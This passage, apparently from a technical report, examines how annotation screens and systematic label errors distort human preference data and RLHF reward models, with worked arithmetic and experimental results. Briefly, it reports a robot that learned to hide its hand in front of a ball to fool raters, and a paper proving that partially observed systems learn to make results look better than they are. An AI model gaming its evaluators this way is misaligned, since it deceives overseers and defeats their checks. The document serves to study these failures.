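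ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that shaped computer vision research in the 2010s, is the best-known case of annotators confirming a proposed label. Its creators searched the web for each category's name and showed the results to online workers, who said whether each image contained an object of that category. This favoured the proposed label because workers weren't asked whether another would fit better. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it could enter the dataset as either "desk" or "keyboard", depending on which search had found it.

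In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that more than a fifth of ImageNet images contained objects from several categories, and that workers often accepted more than one label for the same image. They then had workers choose the label for the main object from a set of plausible candidates, so that no label had the advantage of being the only one on the screen. For preference data, the comparable mistake would be to ask "Is response A better?" instead of "Which response is better?"

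### Text and context the annotator cannot see

Truncation helps responses whose faults come late. Suppose a box shows the first 200 words of each response and some annotators miss the scroll bar. To them, a 500-word answer with a serious mistake in its last paragraph looks sound and may beat a correct 150-word answer. A long answer that builds to a useful conclusion loses, because they see only the preamble. The exported data still contains both complete texts, so the reward model learns from words the annotator never read.

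Language models often write in Markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings, bold text and tables. If the annotation screen doesn't render the formatting, a table appears as lines of vertical bars and a formula appears as code, so annotators would reasonably prefer a response in plain prose. A model trained on their choices could learn to avoid tables and formulas even in a product that displays them properly. If the annotation screen renders the formatting but the product doesn't, annotators' choices instead favour heavily formatted responses, which users then see as raw symbols.

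Hiding earlier messages from annotators helps responses that ignore those messages. If a user mentioned at the start of a conversation that they are vegetarian, but the screen shows only their latest request for a dinner recipe, an annotator may prefer a good chicken recipe to a good lentil one.

Annotators may judge a social media reply differently when they can't see the comment it answers. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), online workers labelled replies as hate, neutral or counter-hate (challenging someone else's hateful comment). Of the replies they labelled counter-hate when they could see the earlier comment, workers who saw the reply alone labelled only 26.2% counter-hate, 55.1% neutral and 18.7% hate. A filter trained on the labels made without context would therefore tend to miss replies that oppose hate, and would treat some of them as hateful.

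OpenAI's 2017 announcement *Learning from Human Preferences* describes simulated robots trained on human preferences between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding it. The raters had a single camera angle and couldn't judge the depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

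The raters' answers were reasonable given what they saw, and the problem could arise even if the software recorded every answer correctly. Training made it worse by rewarding the robot for behaviour that looked right from that angle. A text box that cuts off responses could have a similar effect over several rounds of training. At first, it would favour only responses whose faults happened to fall below the visible part, but the model would then produce more of them.

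In a later theoretical paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed training in which human evaluators see only part of what an AI system does. They proved that under certain conditions the system will learn to make its results look better than they are, to take wasteful steps purely to impress the evaluators, or both. If the developer knows exactly what the evaluators could see and accounts for it, the evaluators' feedback is sometimes enough to recover what they want. In other cases, several goals fit the feedback equally well, and collecting more of it does not help.

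### The order and grouping of questions

In the clearest experiment on screen design, Kern and colleagues recruited 917 annotators and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. Every annotator read the same definitions and then judged up to 50 tweets, from a set of 3,000, as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people judged each tweet under each design.

| Screen design | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
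|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The design changed the share of tweets labelled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share labelled hate speech by up to 6.7. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have ticked one box and stopped, or seeing both categories together may have made them distinguish more sharply between the two. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and wished they had included a version of the single screen with the buttons in a different order. In designs D and E, each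 category got fewer labels when annotators judged it in the second pass than when they judged it in the first, possibly because they were tired.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each design, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They repeated the training ten times per design with different random seeds. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets that have the label and on tweets that don't, and found that no design was clearly best. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2% on test labels from all five designs combined, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the single-screen models in the middle.

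The models' predictions show more directly that the effect of putting both questions on one screen survived training. Kern and colleagues measured agreement between models on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On offensive language, models trained on labels from the four designs that separated the questions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75.

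For hate speech, there was no such divide. The models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, while the majority labels from the different designs agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60. Much of the label disagreement was probably noise that the models smoothed out. Each majority label came from three people, so two groups using the same screen would also have disagreed on some tweets.

An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarize, found larger effects, but not all in the same direction. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. For offensive language, the figures were 33.8% when the question came first and 35.4% when it came second. On a single screen, the figure for offensive language was 40.0%, higher than with two screens, whereas the later experiment found a lower figure with a single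 screen. Layout affected the labels in both experiments, but the direction of the effect in the first didn't predict its direction in the second.

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw tweets. If every annotator gets the items in the same order, such an effect affects the same items each time, and adding annotators will not remove it. Giving each annotator a different random order spreads the effect across the items.

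In preference data, question order could favour responses that are strong on whatever the annotator was just asked about. An annotator who has just rated both responses for correctness may give it extra weight in the overall choice, which helps the more accurate response. A question about tone may help the friendlier one in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' study, annotators answered several rating questions before choosing, and their choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Such a high correlation could come from good judgement or from a wish to stay consistent with earlier answers. To tell the two apart, a project would have to ask some annotators for the overall choice first.

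### Whether the screen or the people changed the verdict

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, 18.6% of harm verdicts changed. Every annotator used the same interface, so this change is not evidence of an interface effect.

The ratings come from a separate project, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person saw the prompts in a different random order. They judged single prompts, not pairs of responses, and nobody saw an alternative layout.

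Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means the person gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, which the researchers took as a sign of stable views. This measure of consistency is debatable because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who pays close attention to those differences may look less consistent than one who gives every prompt about self-harm the same high score.

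The filter was also much broader than "the most inconsistent annotators" suggests, because it removed the half of the group above the median for inconsistency. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, in which case removing the inconsistent half changed 11.3% of verdicts.

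Some of those verdicts would have changed with any smaller group, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which a panel of five can easily reach either verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when the group is split at random, so it is unknown how many changed because of inconsistency. They do show that the consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so using only the consistent half's ratings systematically shifts the labels towards harmful.

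The same person could be consistent about one subject and erratic about another. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes explained more than four times as much of the variation in inconsistency as differences between annotators did. Age, education, politics and the other characteristics they tested predicted almost none of it.

The PRISM cases are better evidence that answers can be unstable, because the same person scored the same text more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 involved no real preference and that only four came from confusion or inattention. In one of those four, the chatbot had repeated the user's message, and the annotator scored it 47 once and 1 another time. The 44 cases leave out everyone who gave similar scores both times, so they can't show how common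 the problem is.

These results make interface effects more plausible, since a person without a settled view may base the answer on where a response appears or where a slider starts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether answers change when the two responses swap places, but their experiments didn't include that test. Researchers can attribute a changed verdict to the interface only if they show different versions of it to the same people or to randomly assigned groups, as Kern and colleagues did with tweets.

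## Why systematic errors do not average out

Labelling errors that consistently favour the same kind of response do not cancel out in a large dataset, because more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. Developers often tolerate some labelling errors because they expect them to cancel out, which is roughly true when the errors are unrelated to the responses. No published study appears to have measured how an interface fault in human preference data changes the learned reward, so the argument rests on arithmetic and on theorems about idealised noise.

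### Random flips shrink the reward margin

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a random fault reverses each stored label with probability e. The file lists A as the winner if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped:

observed p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

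observed p − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The distance of every preference from 50% shrinks by the same factor. As long as e is below one half, the response that people prefer still wins most of its recorded comparisons. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference is log[p / (1 − p)], which falls from 1.39 to 0.75 but stays positive.

A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. As a rough test, A's lead over 50% should be at least twice its standard error. If q is the observed share of comparisons that favor A, this requires about 4q(1 − q) / (q − ½)² comparisons.

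| Flip rate | Observed preference (true value 0.8) | Score difference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 27 |
| One third | 0.60 | 0.41 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 274 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

Annotators rarely judge the same pair many times, so a reward model has to pool what it learns from similar pairs. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) proved that the learned score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward is smooth enough. Their separate result about correct ranking assumes that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, whatever the gap in quality, and a screen that reverses labels breaks that assumption.

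Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and related methods. They assume either that labels flip independently at a single rate e or that labels become less certain as the two responses get closer in quality. For well-separated data, they prove that the model still ranks new pairs almost perfectly until e gets close to one half, and that e can get closer with more training pairs. For poorly separated data, the number of training pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is roughly the growth in the last column of the table. The proof treats the model's internal representations of the prompts as two clusters and covers a limited number of training steps.

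In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the reward still followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that more comparisons would let the noise average out.

Even with unlimited data, however, random flips can reverse the ranking of two responses that annotators never compared directly, because the flips shrink large score differences proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, the score difference for a 99% preference shrinks from 4.60 to 1.35, and for a 90% preference from 2.20 to 1.05. Suppose annotators compare A only with C, and A wins 99% of the time. B beats D 90% of the time, and D beats C 90% of the time. A's true score is 4.60 above C's, and B's is 4.39 above C's. After the flips, A is only 1.35 above C while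 B is 2.09 above it, so the reward model ranks B over A. Enough direct comparisons between A and B would correct this.

### The same errors concentrated in one task type

Suppose a fault reverses one third of all labels and, for every pair, people prefer the better response 80% of the time. The errors could be spread at random or all fall on one task type that makes up a third of the data, such as coding questions. The table assumes the reward model has plenty of data and can recognise the task type.

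| | Errors spread at random | Errors confined to coding |
|---|---|---|
| Observed preference for the better response | 0.6 everywhere | 0.2 in coding, 0.8 elsewhere |
| Learned score difference | 0.41 everywhere | −1.39 in coding, 1.39 elsewhere |
| Pairs ranked the wrong way round | None | Every coding pair |
| Pairwise accuracy on held-out labels with the same fault | 60% | 80% |

The last row could mislead a developer. People choose the better response only 80% of the time, so a reward model trained and tested on correct labels would also score 80%. The model with inverted coding preferences therefore looks as good as one trained on correct labels, while the model that ranks everything correctly looks much worse.

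The two kinds of damage also affect the language model differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that, at the training optimum, a score difference of Δ multiplies the odds of one response over the other by exp(Δ/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 0.5, correct labels multiply the odds of the better response by 16. Random errors reduce that factor to 2.25, and concentrated errors reduce it to 1/16 for coding.

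A developer can compensate for a weak reward by lowering β. A β of about 0.15 would make the randomly damaged reward multiply the odds by 16 again, but it would also amplify any other mistakes in the reward. No positive value of β can correct an inverted reward, because changing β only changes how strongly training pushes in the wrong direction.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that training improves the language model on average if the reward puts all responses in the right order, even if the gaps between the scores are wrong. A reward can meet this condition if errors only shrink the gaps, but not if they reverse the order for a whole type of task.

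The overall flip rate can be low even when most labels in one part of the data are reversed, as in the earlier example of a small task type with 60% of its labels reversed. If the overall flip rate is e and all the flips fall evenly within a share s of the data, the flip rate within that share is e/s, which exceeds one half whenever s is less than 2e.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a general condition for classification into two classes. If every item's flip rate, the chance that its label is switched, is below one half, the best possible classifier is the same for the noisy labels as for the correct ones, even when the rate varies from item to item. A trained classifier usually makes more errors than the best possible one, and its excess error on correct labels can be up to 1 / (1 − 2m) times its excess error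 on noisy labels, where m is the highest flip rate of any item. For m = 0.45 that factor is 10, even if most items have no errors.

Preserving the relative strength of preferences requires additional conditions. A 90% preference with a flip rate of 0.4 is recorded as 58%, which looks weaker than a 70% preference with no flips. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that the order of the probabilities is preserved under certain conditions, chiefly that flips become more common as an item gets closer to an even split. Annotators' own mistakes plausibly follow that pattern, but a script that swaps two columns does not, because it reverses obvious choices as often as difficult ones.

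Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies across samples. This needs a restriction, because in the coding example the average rate is one third, well below one half, yet a model that recognises coding questions will rank every coding pair wrongly. Their expectation relies on controlling the number of wrong labels, but in this example it also matters which pairs are mislabelled. Using the average is reasonable when the flip rate is unrelated to anything the model can detect in the text.

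Whether a systematic fault acts like random noise depends partly on the model. Suppose the reversed third of the labels came from one version of the annotation software, and every version handled the same mix of tasks. The reward model isn't given the version, so it learns the average of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.6, the same as with random flips. If the reversed third were instead the coding tasks, a model too weak to distinguish coding from other tasks would learn roughly the same average. A more capable model would learn the reversed preferences for coding.

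Some systematic errors do less damage than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 with simulated errors in its graded ratings. Performance stayed stable when the ratings shifted systematically, but random errors gradually lowered it. Plausibly, this is because a shift changes the level of the ratings but preserves much of their order. If so, the result doesn't carry over to reversed labels.

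### What shuffling does to a slot advantage

Position bias can enter the Bradley-Terry model as a bonus b for whichever response is in the favoured slot. Let d be the true score difference between A and B. Annotators choose A with probability σ(d + b) when A has the favoured slot, and σ(d − b) when B has it. If the software assigns the slots at random, the observed preference is the average of the two:

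P(A preferred) = ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

For equally good responses, d is zero, and since σ(b) and σ(−b) add up to 1, their average is exactly 50%. For unequal responses, the better one still wins most comparisons, though by a smaller margin. Suppose the favoured slot wins 55% of comparisons between equals, a slightly stronger bias than in Nvidia's human data. Then b is 0.20, and with random slots an 80% preference becomes 79.8%, so the score difference falls only from 1.39 to 1.37.

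If one model's responses always occupy the favoured slot, the second term disappears and the observed preference is σ(d + b) in every comparison. The reward model then learns the bonus as part of the reward for that model's style. With a bonus of 0.20, a model that should win 46% of comparisons appears to win 51%. If β is 0.1, the same bonus multiplies the odds of the favoured style by about 7.4. If the language model initially used two equally good styles equally often, training it to the optimum would raise the favoured style's share from 50% to 88%.

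Incomplete shuffling leaves part of the bonus in place. If A has the favoured slot in a share k of the comparisons, it beats an equally good B with probability ½ + (2k − 1)(σ(b) − ½). When k is 75%, A wins 52.5% of the time, so it keeps about half of its original advantage.

A preselected left option can make the better response appear worse. Suppose people prefer the better response 80% of the time, but 40% of the annotators who prefer the right-hand response submit the form without changing the selection. If the better response is always on the right, it wins only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the recorded comparisons. If its position is randomized, it wins 48% when it is on the right and 88% when it is on the left. The average is 68%, the same as if 20% of the labels were flipped at random.

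*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) explains the case without shuffling. It studies class-conditional noise, the kind that a preselected answer produces, and assumes that the two flip rates are known and add up to less than 1. Under such noise, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for correct labels only in its threshold. In the example, 40% of right-hand answers flip and no left-hand answers do, which moves the threshold from 50% to 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. The right-hand response therefore wins a majority of the labels only if people prefer it more than 83% of the time.

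Swapping the two responses in a reward model reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference, so the training loss stays the same. Nishimori and colleagues use this property to prove that, with shuffling, flips at different rates in the two slots have the same effect on the training loss as flips at their average rate. Here the average of 40% and 0% is 20%. The proof assumes that the flip rate may depend on the answer but not on anything else in the pair. If one model always writes the right-hand response, the flip rate also depends on that model's style, and averaging the two rates hides the 48% result.

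Position bias can do less harm than random label flips when options are assigned to slots at random. Yu (2026, *Ordinal Credit Assignment*) studied agents that learn directly from comparisons of their behaviour, without a reward model. In simulations where 25% of the labels were wrong, independent flips made the method collapse, while errors from position bias or between near-equals barely affected it. Independent flips multiply the learning signal by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. At 25%, this halves the signal, even for clear-cut comparisons.

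Yu concludes that when items are shown in random order, position bias makes the updates noisier but leaves the average update unchanged. This is right about the average update's direction, but its size can change. In the version Yu describes, a share of the labels names whichever item came first. If those labels replace real judgements, the average update shrinks by that share.

### Extra annotators on the same screen

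Projects often collect several judgements per pair and take the majority, which helps against independent errors. If annotators prefer the better response 80% of the time and 20% of their answers are flipped at random, one label identifies the better response 68% of the time and a majority of five does so 81% of the time. If the screen instead reverses every answer, one label is right 20% of the time and a majority of five only 6%, so adding annotators makes the wrong result more consistent.

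Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, without direct evidence, that stress shifts annotators' preferences. The arithmetic for such a shift is the same when the cause is a faulty screen. If 20% of judgements are made under affected conditions, and those conditions raise the preference for one response by 15 percentage points, the average preference for that response rises by 3 points. This shift doesn't depend on the number of annotators, and it remains even if they all work independently.

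Correlation between annotators causes a separate problem by making the estimate less precise. In one illustration, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide about as much precision as 48 independent annotators. A developer who treats them as 1,000 independent annotators will be far too confident in a result that systematic errors may also have shifted.

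Additional annotators do help if enough of them use an interface that works correctly. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) analyses a method that estimates the correct answers from the labels of workers with different reliabilities. It measures the quality of a crowd by the average of (2w − 1)², where w is a worker's probability of being right. A worker who guesses scores 0. A worker who is always wrong scores 1, the same as one who is always right, because the method can learn to reverse that worker's labels.

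The guarantee also requires the average of 2w − 1 to be positive, meaning that workers are right more often than wrong on average. If a faulty version of the interface reverses the answers of 30 out of 100 otherwise perfect workers, the average is 0.4 and the method can identify the affected minority. If it reverses the answers of 70, the average is −0.4, and the method cannot determine from the labels that the larger group is the one affected.

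### How much information a reversed label carries

The structure that makes systematic errors harmful also makes them easier to undo. Information theory treats the path from an annotator's answer to the stored label as a binary channel, which carries one of two symbols and sometimes flips it. Its capacity, in bits per label, is:

C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) measures the uncertainty that the flips add. It is the same for e and 1 − e, so a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries as much information as one wrong 20% of the time, about 0.28 bits. A label that is always wrong carries one full bit, the same as one that is always right, and only a label that is wrong half the time carries no information.

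In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues find the same three cases for classifiers. They assume that a fixed share of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and a fixed share of those labelled negative are really positive, regardless of the examples' content. If the two shares add up to less than 1, the labels preserve the order of the examples by their probability of being positive. If they add up to exactly 1, learning is impossible, and if they add up to more than 1, swapping the two labels restores the order.

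In the example with one third of the labels reversed, each label carries 0.08 bits of information if the errors are random. If the errors are confined to coding and the developer knows it, reversing the coding labels again restores the full bit per label. If the developer knows only that a fault reversed one of three equally large task types, identifying which one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits for the whole dataset, compared with about 27,500 bits to identify which labels a random fault reversed in a file of 30,000. These figures measure how much can be learned from the file about the annotators' answers, which are themselves imperfect evidence of quality.

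Distinguishing systematic errors from real preferences requires information from outside the labels. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that when the chance of a flipped label varies by example, noisy feedback alone generally can't reveal those chances. Their theory covers ratings of single responses, but the same is true of comparisons. If concise coding answers lose 80% of their recorded comparisons, that figure alone doesn't show whether annotators dislike concise code or the software reversed their answers.

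A few trusted judgements from a screen known to work can distinguish between the two explanations. If people prefer one style 80% of the time, whichever style it is, each trusted answer shifts the odds between the explanations by a factor of four. If eight of ten independent answers favour concise code, the net six answers shift the odds towards a reversal by a factor of 4⁶, or about 4,100.

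## What wrong labels do to reward models in experiments

A reward model trained on labels with many random errors can still rank most new pairs correctly. Random errors shrink its reward margins and change the order of individual responses at much lower error rates. Researchers who measured different things have therefore reached opposite conclusions about how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate.

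In most of these experiments, researchers changed some of the labels in an existing dataset on purpose. One experiment used the mistakes of AI judges, and none used labels produced by a known interface fault.

### Random flips in HH-RLHF

Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on each version. Each reward model started from either DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), or Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Because training involves chance, Wu repeated each DeBERTa run with five random seeds and each Gemma run with three. Every model then ranked the responses in the same 8,552 test pairs, which kept their original labels.

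| Labels flipped | DeBERTa's loss of pairwise accuracy, in percentage points | Share of its lead over guessing that it lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

Guessing scores 50%, and DeBERTa scored only about 67% with the original labels, so it had a lead of about 17 points to lose.

The small drops in accuracy understate how many rankings changed, because many of the changes cancel out. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. With 30% flipped, the rankings changed for 20.4% of pairs, about 12% of pairs for the worse and 8% for the better. The flips did not cause all of these changes, since two models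 trained on the original labels with different seeds would also rank some pairs differently.

The reward margin fell much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted an S-shaped curve to the average margin at the five flip rates. The curve dropped to half the original margin at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

Gemma's figure is higher than theory suggests. Random flips at a rate e multiply small score differences by about 1 − 2e and shrink large ones proportionally more. If a model learned exactly the preferences its labels imply, its average margin would halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower. Gemma may not have finished learning, since Wu trained each model for only one pass through the data, or the halfway point estimated from the fitted curve may be too high.

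Some of the original HH-RLHF labels were presumably wrong before Wu flipped any. Wu estimates that 10–15% were and adds the new flips to that rate, which overstates the total because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If that estimate is right, DeBERTa's margin halved when about 23–26% of all labels were wrong.

### Why the tolerance thresholds disagree

Before Wu's experiments, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) had concluded that randomly flipping labels does not affect a reward model's performance until 30–40% of them are flipped. The researchers trained four models on each of four preference datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79–93% of their original accuracy on HH-RLHF and 85–95% on the other three datasets.

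Wu's accuracy results are consistent with these figures, because DeBERTa kept about 93% of its accuracy at the same flip rate. The two papers seem to conflict because Wu emphasizes the margin and Shen and colleagues emphasize accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so halving every score difference would halve the average margin without changing the accuracy.

The share of accuracy that a model keeps can also make the damage look small. If a model scores 70% with correct labels, one that learned nothing would still score 50% by guessing, which is 71% of the original score. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 78.9% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its original score was about 70%, the flips reduced it to about 55%, and the model lost roughly three quarters of its lead over guessing.

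The Llama2-7B result also counts against Wu's suggestion that larger models tolerate more errors. A model with 350 million parameters kept 88.6% of its accuracy on the same data. Wu's two models differed in architecture and learning rate as well as size, so any of these could explain why Gemma's margin withstood more errors.

Wrong labels can improve a reward model's calibration by shrinking its margins. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback lowered the reward model's calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a model predicts and how often those predictions come true. The model had been overconfident, and the flips reduced its confidence.

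Randomly flipping labels mostly makes a reward model less certain. Shen and colleagues saw the predicted probabilities move toward 50% as they flipped more labels. In Wu's experiment, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost none when half the labels were flipped, and confident wrong rankings did not become more common. A fault that reversed most labels for one task type should produce confident wrong rankings on those tasks.

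Testing a reward model only on pairs from its own dataset can also hide losses in accuracy on other data. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset, with and without 25% of the labels randomly flipped. They tested the models on held-out pairs from that dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. Both base models in the table have about 2 billion parameters.

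| Base model and training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs, original labels → 25% flipped | Average RewardBench accuracy, original labels → 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 | 68.8% → 66.0% | 64.5% → 61.1% |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 74.5% → 71.2% | 75.7% → 67.5% |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 72.1% → 69.5% | 68.2% → 67.3% |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 76.6% → 74.5% | 77.5% → 76.4% |

With 40,000 pairs, Gemma 2 lost 3.3 points on the held-out pairs but 8.2 on RewardBench. Its accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 75% to 53%, close to guessing. With ten times as much data, it lost only 1.6 points on reasoning, as expected if random errors average out. The 22-point drop may partly be chance, however, because results in individual categories vary a lot. The older Gemma model got 6.6 points better at reasoning when it trained on 400,000 pairs with flipped labels.

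The 30–40% threshold may not apply to DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates flips whose probability depends on the content of the pair. It reports that the performance of DPO and SimPO, a related method, dropped rapidly as the flip rate rose. The decline was steeper on a dataset where the chosen responses were much better than the rejected ones. These experiments differ from Shen and colleagues' in both training method and error pattern, so either could explain the faster decline.

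The 30–40% threshold and Wu's halving points are not safe limits for interface errors, because both describe flips spread evenly over the data rather than concentrated in one task type.

### Length bias and choosing the best response

Wu found that reward models relied more on response length as the labels got worse. In the main text, Wu reports that the correlation between length and score grew from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with 50% of the labels flipped, but the two figures are different coefficients. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which measures only how closely their rank orders match.

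The appendix gives the Pearson correlation between scores and lengths at every flip rate. It rises from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 at both 10% and 20% flips and 0.29 at 30%, then falls to 0.15 at 50%. The Spearman correlation peaks at 0.39 with 50% flips, so scores followed the order of the lengths most closely there. If the Spearman correlation with the original labels was above 0.16, however, the increase was smaller than a rise from 0.16 to 0.39.

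Wu attributes the drop in Pearson correlation at 50% to scores being compressed toward zero. But shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change that correlation, so the relationship must also have become less linear.

Labels flipped at random half the time contain no information, so the reward model's preference for length at that flip rate must come from something else, such as the language model's original weights. An interface fault that favours long responses could add to this preference by training the reward model to score them higher.

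Wu used Best-of-N selection to test how wrong labels affect what users would read. In this method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 responses to each of 200 HH-RLHF prompts. Each reward model trained on flipped labels selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses.

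With a reward model trained on the original labels, choosing the response it scored highest raised the grade by 0.335 over choosing one at random. The gain shrank as Wu flipped more labels and disappeared at 50%. The smaller gains at lower flip rates show that the flips changed which responses ranked first, because shrinking every score by the same factor would have left the top response the same. But the grades came from another reward model, so they measure agreement with that model and only indirectly what people would prefer.

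The score each reward model gave the response it picked kept rising as N grew, even when 50% of the labels were flipped. Wu describes this as an illusion of improvement. It would happen with any scoring rule, including random numbers, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watched only this score would see apparent progress even if the reward model had learned nothing.

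### Errors that depend on the pair

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it mostly intact. DeBERTa changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips. The 40% is close to the 43.7% Wu measured after flipping half of all labels at random.

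This result is surprising because flipping a label should do little harm when annotators are almost evenly split on the pair. Clear-cut pairs contain more information about what people prefer, so reversing their labels should do more damage. Wu argues that close pairs have a disproportionate influence on training. That is true of correct labels, but a reversed label on a clear-cut pair affects the scores even more.

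Part of the answer may be how Wu measured the margins, which the paper does not explain. If Wu used only the size of the margin, the smallest margins belong to pairs the reward model scored almost equally, but if Wu kept the sign, they belong to pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label, and many of those labels may be wrong.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that flipping the labels on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength improved the reward model, and concluded that many of those labels had been incorrect. In Yu's simulations, wrong labels on pairs of responses of nearly equal quality also did little harm. Wu's result matters for interface design because position bias is most likely to change an annotator's choice when two responses are close in quality, but other researchers would need to repeat it before developers could treat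 it as a general rule.

In the broadest comparison of error patterns, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots to move using preferences between short segments of their behaviour. A program always preferred the segment with the higher true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10–40% of these labels, either uniformly at random or according to features of the two segments. The table shows the average final score over five runs with 30% of the labels flipped (higher is better).

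| Which labels were more likely to flip | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 363 | 473 | 313 |
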